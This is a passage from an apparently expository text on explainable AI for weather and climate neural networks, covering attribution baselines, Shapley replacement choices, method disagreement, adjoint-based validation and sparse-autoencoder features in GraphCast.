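### One prediction, four baselines

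Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) showed in *Carefully choose the baseline* how much the division of a forecast among its inputs depends on the baseline. They used 80 runs of a climate model covering 1850 to 2100, all with the same greenhouse gases but different natural fluctuations. Their small neural network takes one year's temperature map from one run, made up of 10,512 grid points, and predicts that year's global temperature averaged over all the runs. To do this well, it has to detect the warming that the runs share and ignore the fluctuations. Its average error on runs it was not trained on was about 0.07 °C.

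They then explained a single prediction, 15.4 °C for the year 2022 in one run, against four baselines from that run or from zero.

| Baseline map | Network's output for it | Difference to divide | Where the scores are largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | A broad band from 55°S to 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | The Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, the Southern Ocean, the North Pacific |
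| The simulated year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | The North Pacific and Southern Oceans, weakly |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | The Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, the Southern Ocean, the North Pacific |

Integrated gradients and a version of SHAP gave almost identical maps for each baseline, so the differences between the rows come from the baseline. With the 1850–1880 average as the baseline, the map shows which regions made the network's 2022 prediction warmer than its prediction for the nineteenth century. The Himalayas stand out on this map but not on the one with a baseline of zero. With 2025 as the baseline, the scores divide up a difference of only 0.3 °C. The Pacific's natural temperature swing (ENSO) was active in the simulated 2025, but the scores did not highlight it. Mamalakis and colleagues infer that the network had learned to ignore ENSO because it is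 a fluctuation.

They interpret the zero-baseline map as a sign that the network learned that heat stored in the tropics and subtropics keeps the planet well above 0 °C. Another explanation is that a score grows with an input's distance from the baseline, and the tropics are farthest from 0 °C. The training data also contained no planet at 0 °C everywhere, so these scores partly reflect how the network responds to an input unlike any it was trained on. The historical baseline is more informative, but even that map doesn't show where the world warmed most. The high latitudes warmed strongly but received scores near zero, perhaps because their temperatures fluctuate too much to be a reliable sign of global warming.

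The same holds for the mayor's dengue table, whose baseline was the average forecast. If the analyst had compared this week with the same week last year, and equally heavy rain had fallen then, integrated gradients would have given rainfall a score of zero. The statement "Rain added 60 cases" is incomplete without a baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues found that geoscientists who used these methods typically did not discuss the baseline.

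### Inputs that always agree

Calculating Shapley values requires the model's output when some inputs are unknown. A model can't run with an input missing, so the analyst has to substitute values for the unknown inputs, and there is more than one way to choose them.

Suppose two rain gauges stand side by side. Each reports 1 on a wet day and 0 on a dry day, they always agree, and half of all days are wet. The model receives both readings but uses only the first:

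forecast = 10 × x₁

Today both gauges report 1, so the forecast is 10. The average forecast is 5, which leaves 5 to divide between the gauges.

With independent replacement, the analyst fills in a missing reading from the records of all days, regardless of the other gauge's reading today. With conditional replacement, the analyst uses only days that match the known reading. If x_S stands for the known readings and X_rest for the missing ones, independent replacement gives v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)] and conditional replacement gives v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

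| Readings known | Output, independent replacement | Output, conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 |
| Gauge 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Gauge 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

The two columns differ only where gauge 2 alone is known. Conditional replacement uses the fact that gauge 1 must read 1 whenever gauge 2 does.

With independent replacement, gauge 1 adds 5 whether it comes first or second, and gauge 2 never adds anything, so the scores are 5 and 0. With conditional replacement, whichever gauge comes first adds 5 and the other adds nothing. Each gauge comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 2.5.

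Both pairs of scores accurately describe the model's forecast, rather than the causes of rain. The scores of 5 and 0 describe the model's calculation, since changing only the second reading would never change the forecast. The scores of 2.5 and 2.5 describe the information in the readings, since someone who could see only gauge 2 could predict the model's output as well as someone who could see only gauge 1.

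In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) used the same example without the factor of 10 to argue for independent replacement. Entering chosen numbers into a program is an intervention on its inputs, and independent replacement calculates the average result. This requires no knowledge of what causes what outside the computer. SHAP's inventors had proposed conditional replacement in theory, but their software used independent replacement as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the approximation was the better definition. They seem to be right when the goal is to find what drives the forecast, because an input with no effect on the output should score zero.

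But independent replacement runs the model on days when one gauge reports rain and the other doesn't, and no such day exists. The models 10x₁, 10x₂, 5x₁ + 5x₂ and 40x₁ − 30x₂ make identical forecasts on every real day, like the rival rules for the heat-alert city. Independent replacement gives the two gauges scores of 5 and 0 in the first model, 0 and 5 in the second, 2.5 and 2.5 in the third, and 20 and −15 in the fourth. Conditional replacement gives each gauge 2.5 in all four. An engineer would want to know how the models differ in case a gauge breaks, but the differences appear only when the gauges disagree.

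Many weather variables depend on one another. Wind depends on pressure, for example, and the amount of water vapour that air can hold depends on its temperature. If a program keeps today's humidity but takes the temperature from a much colder day, the air can end up with more vapour than is physically possible. If it keeps a hurricane's winds but replaces the low pressure at its centre, the resulting storm could not exist. Integrated gradients has a similar fault because it gradually blends one map into another. Halfway between a map with a hurricane off Florida and a map with one off Texas, it produces a map with two weak hurricanes. A neural network wasn't trained on such states, and its response to them may have little to do with how it forecasts real weather. Higgs and colleagues say that no one has yet measured how much this distorts attributions in realistic Earth system models.

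Each remedy has a drawback. Conditional replacement needs a good estimate of how all the inputs vary together, which is hard to get for thousands of grid points. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes deliberately setting each known input and letting the others respond as they would in the world. In the gauge example, x₁ and x₂ then get 5 and 0 if x₁ causes x₂, but 2.5 each if x₂ causes x₁, so the analyst has to know beforehand which input causes the other. A simpler remedy is to drop inputs. Higgs and colleagues describe a study of monsoon storms in which researchers removed inputs until no two had a correlation of 0.5 or more.

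Analysts can also group related inputs and score each group. *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* tested this on FogNet, a neural network that predicts coastal fog, and found that the explanations depended heavily on how the grid was divided into groups. It recommends comparing several groupings because a single one can mislead.

### Disagreement between methods

Many analysts run several methods on the same prediction and get conflicting results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such conflicts. One described a refused loan for which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

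The team compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. For images, the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001. LIME and a version of SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 on images when both scored larger patches. When participants in an online study were asked how to settle such conflicts, 86% of their answers were either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or an admission that they didn't know.

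Some of this disagreement is only apparent. On data about criminal defendants, Krishna and colleagues found that the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and input times gradient with integrated gradients, but the two pairs consistently disagreed with each other. The first pair measures sensitivity (such as 120 cases per 100 mm) and the second measures attribution (such as 80 cases), so their results should differ.

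Higgs and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026 with a neural network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solutions are chaotic, as weather is. The methods fell into three groups: sensitivities, attributions with a built-in baseline, and attributions with a chosen baseline. Correlations between the first two groups were close to zero, from −0.08 to 0.02. Methods within the same group could still differ. Input times gradient had a correlation of 0.95 with LRP under the ε- and γ-rules, but only 0.68 under the α1β0 rule. These correlations don't show which method is more accurate, which has to be tested on a case with a known answer.

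Practice still lags behind research on attribution methods. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026, *Position*) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners and found that they used 16 different attribution techniques. As reasons for choosing a method, 53% cited ease of use or good documentation, 47% cited popularity and 29% cited rigorous research support. 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

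### What the impossibility results rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a large class of methods and models, inferring from a positive score that raising the input would raise the forecast can be no better than guessing. People often make this inference.

A case with one input shows why. Two models predict hospital admissions from temperature. Both predict 100 admissions at the baseline of 20 °C and 130 at today's 35 °C. Model A's forecast rises steadily with temperature. Model B's rises to 145 at 30 °C and then falls, perhaps because people stay indoors in extreme heat. Any complete method must give temperature a score of 130 − 100 = +30 in both models, yet one more degree would raise A's forecast and lower B's. The score depends only on the forecasts at 20 °C and 35 °C, so it doesn't show how a small change from today's temperature would affect the forecast.

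The general theorem has three conditions:

1. The method is complete and also linear, which here means that if a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify.
2. The type of model is flexible enough to take any shape near today's input and to bend freely elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are.
3. The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the analyst is asking about.

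Under these conditions, for every possible score, there is a model whose forecast rises with the input near its present value and another whose forecast falls, and both receive that score. The same is true of any other two ways a model might respond near that value. A test that uses only the score therefore cannot guarantee a rate of correct detections higher than its worst-case rate of false alarms, and a coin toss can do as well. This also applies to a score of zero. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the results for patient survival, but the scores alone do not support that conclusion.

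A worst case may be rare, so the team also tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether the scores could be used to tell which direction of change in an input would raise the output, and whether the output responded much to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

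The theorem does not rule out every use of these methods. If a model is linear, these methods recover its behaviour exactly. A gradient reliably shows the effect of a sufficiently small change. An analyst who knows more about the model, for instance that its forecast never falls as temperature rises, can rule out model B. And the scores still divide the difference between a forecast and its baseline, as they are defined to do.

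An analyst can also test directly how a model responds to a change by making the change and running the model again. The analyst who reset the late clinic returns did this on a small scale. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that if there is a known limit on how steeply a model's output can change, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect a response to any of ten inputs more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Each rerun of a weather model has to start from an atmosphere that could exist, so the analyst usually has to change many inputs together and can attribute the result only to the whole group.

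## Testing explanations where the right answer is known

Two attribution methods can differ on whether an input counted for or against a prediction. *Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a neural network that predicts the decade from a map of one year's temperatures. The maps came from 40 runs of a climate model covering 1920 to 2080, so the network could identify a decade by how far global warming had progressed. For the year 2068, SHAP and LRP gave opposite signs to some areas of the map.

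Nobody has a correct explanation of this network to compare others against. In such cases, researchers usually check whether an explanation has properties a correct one should have.

### Three tests that need no reference

In a removal test, the analyst replaces the highest-scoring 1% of grid points with a neutral value, then the top 2%, and so on up to 50%, rerunning the network each time. If the scores are right, the network should soon predict a different decade. A variant replaces random groups of points and checks whether the output changes most for the groups with the highest total scores.

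In a randomisation test, the analyst keeps the map the same but adds noise to the network's weights, one layer at a time, and computes the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the network has learned.

A stability test adds slight noise to the temperature map, on the assumption that the explanation should then change only slightly.

Bommer and colleagues applied these tests to nine methods and compared each method with an explanation made of random numbers. For tests on which a perfect score is 0, they calculated:

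skill = 1 − (the method's score ÷ the random explanation's score)

A skill of 1 is perfect and a skill of 0 is no better than random.

| Test | Skill | Best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0.6 at most | Input times gradient, integrated gradients, and LRP with the z-rule (the ε-rule without its ε) |
| Randomisation | 0.58 to 0.99 | The gradient, and methods that average it over noisy copies of the input or the network |
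| Stability | 0.85 to 0.93 | Little difference between methods |

No method ranked first on every test. The team chose LRP with the z-rule for this network and suggested running a gradient method alongside it. They also repeated the tests on a convolutional network, which responds to local patterns in the map. The removal and randomisation results were similar, but stability varied much more between methods.

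This ranking partly reflects the tests themselves. Bommer and colleagues point out that a removal test favours attributions over gradients by design, because it measures how much an input contributes. If the neutral value is zero, the test also favours attributions with a zero baseline, which the team used for integrated gradients and SHAP. An attribution with another baseline could describe the network accurately and still score lower.

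The team also checked whether the highest scores fell in the North Atlantic, where a patch of cooling is a known feature of climate change. Every method did poorly. The explanations may have been wrong, or the network may have relied on other regions, and the test can't show which.

### Why weather makes these tests harder

Removal tests can create impossible weather data. In the rain-gauge model 40x₁ − 30x₂, the two gauges never disagree, and the model correctly forecasts 10 on a wet day. If an analyst replaces only the first reading with 0, the forecast drops to −30. This would count as a huge effect in a removal test, even though that pair of readings never occurs. Higgs and colleagues suggest changing physically connected variables or neighbouring areas together, but that tests only the group's total score.

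Another remedy is to discard inputs and retrain the model. Higgs and colleagues describe a 2022 study of fine-particle air pollution in which LRP assigned about 80% of the total relevance to a small subset of the inputs. A network retrained on that subset forecast about as well as the original. The subset was evidently enough for the forecast, but the original network may still have used the other inputs. If a discarded input varies with one that remains, the retrained network can get the same information from the remaining one.

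A stability test penalises explanations that change abruptly, even when they should. When the atmosphere is near a threshold, a tiny change in the starting conditions can send a storm along a different track. An accurate explanation of a good model would change just as sharply and score poorly, while a useless method that returned the same map for every forecast would score perfectly.

Randomisation tests don't require impossible weather as input, but a wrong explanation method can still pass them. A program that mistakenly reversed every sign in the gradient would get the same score as a correct one, because its maps would change just as much when the network's weights were randomised. In a related test, the analyst asks for an explanation of a decade that the network did not predict and checks that the map differs from the one for the predicted decade. Bommer and colleagues found low skill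 on this test, from 0.1 to 0.58. They attribute this to gradual warming, which makes neighbouring decades look alike, so even good explanations of them should be similar.

### A chaotic system with known equations

In a 2022 benchmark described by Higgs and colleagues, Mamalakis and colleagues generated artificial data from a formula that adds up a separate function of each input, so they knew each input's true contribution, which was the value of its own term. The benchmark confirmed that sensitivities differ from attributions, but the formula has no joint effects, which are the hardest part of a forecast to divide among the inputs.

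Higgs and colleagues included joint effects by using Lorenz-63, the chaotic system on which they had compared the methods with one another. It has three variables:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The team trained a small network to predict all three values 0.25 time units ahead, with a normalised error of 0.67% on new data. They then used the equations to calculate how much a small change in each starting value should change each later value. These true sensitivities don't depend on the network. The team put them into the formulas for input times gradient and integrated gradients to get two more references, one for each group of attribution methods.

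Except for LRP's α1β0 rule, the methods matched the references built for them. The sizes of their scores had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, but only 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. Signs were a less demanding test because they agreed 65% to 76% of the time even with a mismatched reference, compared with 90% to 100% for the matching one. A researcher who used the wrong reference could therefore conclude that a sound method had failed. The α1β0 rule, however, was at fault, because other LRP rules matched the reference on the same network.

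The team also compared the network's explanations with the physics in different parts of the Lorenz-63 path, which is shaped like a butterfly. Nearby states stay close together within each wing but separate quickly in the corridor between the wings. The network's forecasts tended to be less accurate in the corridor, as expected, because small errors grow there. Yet its explanations matched the physics best in the corridor and poorly in the wings, where its forecasts were good.

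Higgs and colleagues suggest that errors in the wings grow so slowly that a network with the wrong sensitivities can still forecast well. A good forecast there is weak evidence that the network has learned how the system works. The contrast with the corridor is less sharp than this suggests, since the rank correlation between forecast error and their measure of local stretching was only 0.23. The measure of agreement may also favour the corridor. One direction of change dominates there, so an explanation that gets this direction right will score well even if it is wrong about the others.

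### How an accurate forecast can hide wrong sensitivities

Training usually rewards a network for accurate forecasts and constrains its sensitivities only indirectly. Suppose the true number of dengue cases in a week is 100 + 10T, where T is the temperature in degrees above normal, and a network has learned:

forecast = 100 + 10T + 0.5 sin(40T)

This forecast is never wrong by more than half a case. But its gradient, 10 + 20 cos(40T), varies between −10 and 30, so at some temperatures it implies that warming reduces dengue. The gradient describes the forecast's response only to extremely small changes in T. If an analyst raises T by one degree and reruns the model, the forecast rises by 9 to 11 cases, close to the true 10.

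The rain-gauge model 40x₁ − 30x₂ has a different fault. Suppose the correct rule is 10x₁. The model matches this rule when the two gauges have the same reading, as they do on every real day. Its gradient is 40 for the first gauge and −30 for the second, which accurately predicts how the model responds to a change of any size in either reading. But that response is wrong, because under the correct rule the output changes by 10 for each unit of the first reading and doesn't depend on the second.

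An analyst can tell these faults apart by moderately changing an input and rerunning the model. In the wavy dengue model, the gradient does not correctly predict how the model responds to the change. In the rain-gauge model it does, so the analyst can detect the fault only by comparing the model's response with the true response.

### Four forecasts of convection

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*. They simulated convection, the circulation of a fluid heated from below and cooled from above, in a two-dimensional box. They trained four networks on the same 50 simulations and tested them on another 20. For exactly the system the networks had learned, an adjoint of the simulation gave the true sensitivities of the average temperature in a small target region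 20 steps ahead.

| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Cosine similarity to the true sensitivities | Relative error of the sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 0.3 | about 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | about 0.3 | about 2 |

All four networks forecast well, with average errors below about 12% even after 100 steps. Their sensitivities differed far more. A cosine similarity of 1 means two maps have the same pattern, and 0 means the patterns are unrelated. The relative error is the size of the difference between a network's map and the true map, divided by the size of the true map. A map of all zeros would have a relative error of exactly 1, and three of the networks did worse than that on average.

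The Swin Transformer was almost as accurate as the best network over these 20 steps. In one test case, the true sensitivity to temperature formed a continuous band along the side of a plume that later drifted into the target. The Swin Transformer instead had scattered patches of both signs, and little sensitivity along much of the band. It also eventually did worse than AFNO on a more conventional check, the total heat that the fluid carries upwards. That result suggested a problem, but a single total can't show which dependencies are wrong.

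The poor match with the adjoint has two possible causes. The gradients might misdescribe the networks, or they might correctly describe networks that had learned the wrong dependencies. To find out, Chen and colleagues added perturbations of various sizes to the starting state and reran both the simulation and the networks. This allowed three comparisons:

1. They compared the adjoint's prediction with the simulation's actual response. The two agreed closely except for the largest perturbations, so sensitivities were an adequate guide to changes of this size.
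2. They compared each network's gradient with the same network's actual response. These also agreed closely, so the gradients described the networks correctly.
3. They compared each network's response with the simulation's. The differences were much larger than the small errors in the first comparison, so the networks had learned wrong dependencies.

The same check can diagnose other models:

| Does the gradient predict the model's own response? | Does the model respond as the real system does? | Diagnosis |
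|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both are sound for changes of the size tested |
| No | Yes | The explanation misdescribes a sound model |
| Yes | No | The explanation is faithful, but the model has learned wrong dependencies |
| No | No | Both are at fault |

The weaker convection networks resemble the rain-gauge model, whose gradient accurately describes the model's response, even though that response is wrong. An analyst who saw only that the gradient didn't match the adjoint might have blamed the gradient and tried another explanation method, but that would not have corrected the network.

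Wrong dependencies also matter to people who never ask for an explanation. Forecasters often run a model from many slightly different starting states to estimate how uncertain its forecast is. A network that responds wrongly to those differences can produce a wrong estimate of the uncertainty, even if its single best forecast is accurate. The Swin Transformer responded least accurately of the four networks. Chen and colleagues suspect that some networks did better because of their designs, but they have not separated the effect of design from other possible causes, such as the number of parameters.

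The check works better for sensitivities than for attributions. For example, a single rerun cannot confirm a Shapley value, because that value is an average over many combinations of inputs. The comparison with the truth was possible only because the "real system" was a simulation with known equations.

### Weather models and their physical counterparts

The adjoint of a physics-based model is the nearest thing to a known answer for real weather. It describes that model well, at least for small changes, but the model only approximates the atmosphere.

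Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, used such an adjoint to study Xynthia, a storm that killed more than 50 people in Europe in 2010. They calculated how the wind energy over the Bay of Biscay depended on conditions 36 hours earlier in a neural weather model called SFNO. An earlier study had done the same with a physics-based model, COAMPS. In both models, the storm's strength depended heavily on a narrow filament of moist air that stretched from west of the Azores towards Portugal. The maps of sensitivity to temperature and north–south wind were also very similar.

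The team then changed SFNO's starting state in the direction its gradients indicated. This strengthened the storm's winds, and the opposite change weakened them by a similar amount. When the team moved the change 20° west, where the sensitivity was low, the forecast stayed almost the same. This is good evidence that the gradients describe SFNO correctly.

It is less certain whether SFNO has learned the right physics. The team calls the comparison with COAMPS "purely qualitative", because the models differ in their starting data, grids and measures of humidity. SFNO was also sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere, and the team knows of no physical reason for this. It relied heavily on geopotential, which describes the height of pressure surfaces, and its surface pressure responded less to the altered conditions than COAMPS's did. Xynthia was also in SFNO's training data, but the team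 thinks memorisation is unlikely because it made up only 0.01% of the samples.

Doyle and Lloveras (2026), in *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*, report a correlation of at least 0.7 between neural and physics-based sensitivities in more than 100 cases. That would be much stronger support than a single storm provides, but they don't explain in their workshop slides how they selected the cases or calculated the correlation.

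A test of GraphCast had less favourable results. Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, compared it with the adjoint of MPAS-A, a physics-based model. They also tested NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with learned rules for processes such as cloud formation. They first checked their calculations by computing the same number in two ways, and the results agreed to 15 digits. Any strange sensitivities would therefore come from the model being tested, not from an error in computing them.

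The team changed the wind at one point in the jet stream and followed the effect for six hours. Air moving at 50 metres per second in a jet stream travels about 1,080 km in that time. In MPAS-A, the effect moved downstream. In GraphCast, an effect also appeared downstream, but a strong one remained at the original point.

Tian and colleagues then worked backwards from the temperature at a single point. In MPAS-A, that temperature depended on temperatures upstream six hours earlier, while in GraphCast it depended on earlier temperatures only at that point. GraphCast was also about ten times as sensitive to humidity as MPAS-A. NeuralGCM showed the upstream pattern, but with noise at various heights, which the team suspects came from the model's learned rules. According to Higgs and colleagues, Tian's team reported the same findings in a 2026 journal article.

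Not all of these differences count against the neural models. The MPAS-A adjoint leaves out processes such as convection, through which humidity can affect temperature, whereas the neural models' gradients include them. This omission could account for some of GraphCast's stronger response to humidity, but it is less likely to explain an effect that stays in place while the jet stream moves past it.

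The results for Xynthia and GraphCast are compatible. Baño-Medina and colleagues used SFNO to study wind energy averaged over a whole bay 36 hours ahead, while Tian and colleagues used other models to study single points over six hours. Averaging over an area can hide noise that is visible at a single point. A model could therefore show fairly well which region matters for a storm but still be unreliable about the effect of one measurement.

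Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast's gradients to adjust its starting conditions repeatedly until its forecasts fitted the weather that followed. This requires knowing the outcome, so it is not yet a way to improve real forecasts. Across 732 forecasts from 2020, the adjustments reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. The gradients are evidently a good guide to how GraphCast's own forecasts respond to changes in starting conditions.

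The adjustments are a poorer guide to the atmosphere. When the researchers started Pangu-Weather from the same adjusted conditions, its error fell by at most 21%. If the adjustments had only corrected mistakes in the description of the atmosphere, Pangu-Weather should have improved about as much as GraphCast, so much of GraphCast's gain seems to have come from compensating for its own errors. Vonich and Hakim had earlier tried the method on a single heatwave and found comparable gains in both models, so conclusions from any one event, including Xynthia, should be treated with caution.

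Neural models may also agree with physics-based models partly because they were trained on ERA5, which ECMWF produced using a physics-based model. Higgs and colleagues describe a network called GraphDOP that learned directly from observations instead. Its sensitivities were also physically coherent, so a neural model does not need data from a simulation to learn realistic dependencies.

### El Niño without a reference

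Chen and colleagues had no suitable adjoint for forecasts of El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific. They studied CTEFNet, a network that uses 12 months of ocean and atmosphere data to predict an index of Pacific sea temperatures for the next 24 months. They tested it on 11 real El Niño events from 1980 to 2021, which were not in its training data because it was trained on climate simulations.

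The sensitivities were consistent across events, even when the team left out the extreme El Niños of 1982–83, 1997–98 and 2015–16 one at a time. They also predicted how CTEFNet's forecasts would change when the team altered sea temperatures and winds in three regions. The patterns fitted established accounts of how El Niño develops. For forecasts about nine months ahead, for example, the predicted index rose with warmer water in the eastern tropical Pacific and with more westerly winds, which weaken the trade winds and let warm water spread eastwards. The index also rose with cooler water in the tropical North Atlantic, which earlier research had linked to weaker trade winds in the Pacific.

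Consistency across events and accurate predictions of CTEFNet's responses are evidence only about CTEFNet. The Swin Transformer's gradients also predicted its responses, yet they gave a mostly wrong picture of the fluid. The case for CTEFNet's realism therefore rests on the fit with established accounts, which is a judgement of plausibility. Researchers have proposed many links between El Niño and the Pacific, Atlantic and Indian oceans, so they could probably have found a mechanism for several other patterns. The maps may also make the sensitivities look tidier than they are, because they show only statistically significant grid points.

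Chen and colleagues accept that this consistency with known dynamics is not direct validation. It still has some value, because a strong sensitivity with the wrong sign in the eastern Pacific would have counted against the network. A more direct test would require the adjoint of a combined ocean and atmosphere model, or a large set of simulations with altered starting conditions.

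## Looking inside a model or building one that can be read

Gradients and reruns show how a forecast responds to its inputs, but not what happens inside the model. Researchers can also record the activity inside a network while it forecasts, change part of it and see how the forecast changes. A more radical option is to build a model that people can read.

### Splitting up GraphCast's activity

GraphCast represents the weather internally as 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points on a mesh around the globe. In each of 16 layers, the model passes information between points and updates these numbers. A final step converts the result into a weather map for six hours ahead.

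The 512 numbers, or neurons, are hard to interpret individually because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Suppose a point had only two neurons, and a storm set them to 6 and 8 while desert heat set them to 6 and −4.5. The first neuron is 6 in both cases, so it can't distinguish a storm from desert heat. The two neurons together can distinguish them by direction, since the storm lies 10 units along (0.6, 0.8) and desert heat lies 7.5 units along (0.8, −0.6).

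A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for such directions, which researchers call features. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, fitted one to GraphCast's activity after the eighth layer. It has two steps:

z = TopK(W_enc(v − b))

v̂ = W_dec z + b

Here v is the list of 512 numbers at one point and b is a constant offset. The first step calculates the strength of each of 4,096 features, keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. The second step rebuilds v by multiplying each kept feature's direction by its strength and adding the results. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to make the rebuilt list v̂ as close as possible to v. Because only 32 features can be active at once, each has to account for much of the activity.

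The training data came from running GraphCast one step forward from the weather at six-hour intervals over 40 years, which produced 2.39 billion lists of 512 numbers each. The procedure uses no meteorological labels, so the features are identified only by number.

### How a feature gets a name

Researchers name some features by looking at maps of where they are active. Feature 1710 is active in the Arctic, and its extent grows and shrinks each year with the sea ice, although GraphCast receives no data on sea ice. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the network infers the ice from other variables, but they stress that they have shown only a correlation. They also fitted an autoencoder to a copy of GraphCast with random weights. The features from this copy had daily and yearly rhythms too, so a rhythm alone doesn't show that GraphCast has learned anything. Most of them, however, marked fixed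 regions of the globe.

For tropical cyclones, the pair used a more systematic method called probing. They took a dataset in which volunteers had outlined cyclones on weather maps, and for each feature they fitted a formula for the probability that a mesh point lies inside a cyclone:

p = σ(az + c)

Here z is the feature's strength, a and c are fitted constants, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The best feature, number 3243, had an F1 score of 0.48, while the best single neuron scored 0.01. (F1 combines the share of flagged points that were in cyclones with the share of cyclone points that the formula flagged, and 1 is perfect.) Feature 3243 followed individual storms such as Hurricane Ida in 2021, but its F1 score shows that "tropical cyclone" describes it only roughly.

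The same method found features for atmospheric rivers, the long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain to coasts, although a single neuron already scored 0.30 for them. It found none for atmospheric blocking, a stalled pressure pattern that can hold a heatwave in place; the best score was 0.1. GraphCast may still represent blocking, perhaps across many features, but this autoencoder cannot show whether blocking drove a particular forecast.

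The features also depend on the autoencoder. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five autoencoders on the same layer, changing only the random starting point. The best cyclone feature's typical F1 score ranged from 0.345 to 0.512. It was far ahead of the runner-up in one autoencoder and almost level with it in another. In each autoencoder, however, several features corresponded to a cyclone's position, and some of those also matched the shape of its pressure field. It is therefore safer to say that GraphCast holds information about cyclones than that it has a cyclone feature.

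Liu and colleagues also compared layers and found that, in the deeper ones, the leading feature matched the cyclone's position six hours later better than its present position, as one would expect if those layers were closer to producing the forecast. But they point out that a feature can match a storm without GraphCast using it. The same caution applies to the preliminary results in the next study. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (Tempest, Bevlich and Craig, 2026) looked for the combinations of neurons that vary most within a chosen region, and found one that followed troughs of low pressure and another that followed humidity.

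### Strengthening and weakening a hurricane

To find out whether GraphCast uses feature 3243, MacMillan and Ouellette changed its strength during a forecast. At every six-hour step they stopped at the eighth layer, altered that one feature and let the network continue:

v_new = v + γ × z × d

Here z is the feature's strength, d is its direction, and γ sets the size of the change. With γ = −0.5, the storm's part of v in the two-neuron example goes from (6, 8) to (3, 4). The rest of v stays the same, including anything the autoencoder didn't reconstruct, so reconstruction errors don't affect the forecast.

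They ran ten-day GraphCast forecasts starting just before Hurricane Ida intensified rapidly, with values of γ from −0.5 to 0.5. Higher values produced a stronger hurricane and lower values a weaker one. At the highest value the storm grew without limit, but at the others it kept roughly to its path and died out over land. The other cyclones they tried responded similarly.

They also checked the altered storms against physical laws. In a real hurricane, the inward pull of low pressure roughly balances the outward forces on the circling air, so pressure and wind have to change together. In the altered storms, pressure and wind did change together for moderate values of γ, which suggests that the feature is connected to more than wind speed. MacMillan and Ouellette note that later layers might instead be repairing whatever unphysical state the intervention creates, but the feature drives the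 forecast in either case.

### Correcting storms that are too weak

GraphCast tends to forecast too little strengthening in storms that intensify rapidly. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, used MacMillan and Ouellette's autoencoder to study seven such storms. They named features by checking which weather variables were unusual wherever a feature was active, and chose two. One went with convection, here the rise of warm, moist air, and the other with vorticity, the spin of the air, at low levels. Within 1,500 km of the storm's starting position, they changed each feature by this rule:

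f′ = f + (α − 1) × max(f − f_normal, 0)

The feature's strength is f, and f_normal is its usual strength at that place and time of year without a storm. An α of 0 removes the storm's excess over f_normal, an α of 1 changes nothing, and an α of 3 triples the excess.

A storm strengthens as the pressure at its centre falls, which meteorologists call deepening. Removing the excess convection activity reduced the forecast deepening by a median of 2.5 hectopascals (hPa), and removing the excess vorticity activity reduced it by 3.0 hPa. For control features that are active equally often around the globe, the median reduction was under 0.1 hPa. However, the controls were only about 2% as active inside the storm as the convection features, which weakens the comparison because there was little activity to remove.

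Gu and Last then amplified the features to see whether the forecasts would improve. With the best α for each storm, amplifying the convection feature reduced the pressure error by a median of 51%, and amplifying the vorticity feature reduced it by 42%. But a forecaster can't know the best α until the storm is over, so Gu and Last also ran a fairer test, in which they chose α for each storm from the results for the other six.

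| Correction | Median error, best α for each storm (hPa) | Median error, α from the other storms (hPa) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Convection amplified | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| Vorticity amplified | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Average error of the other storms added | – | 2.3 |

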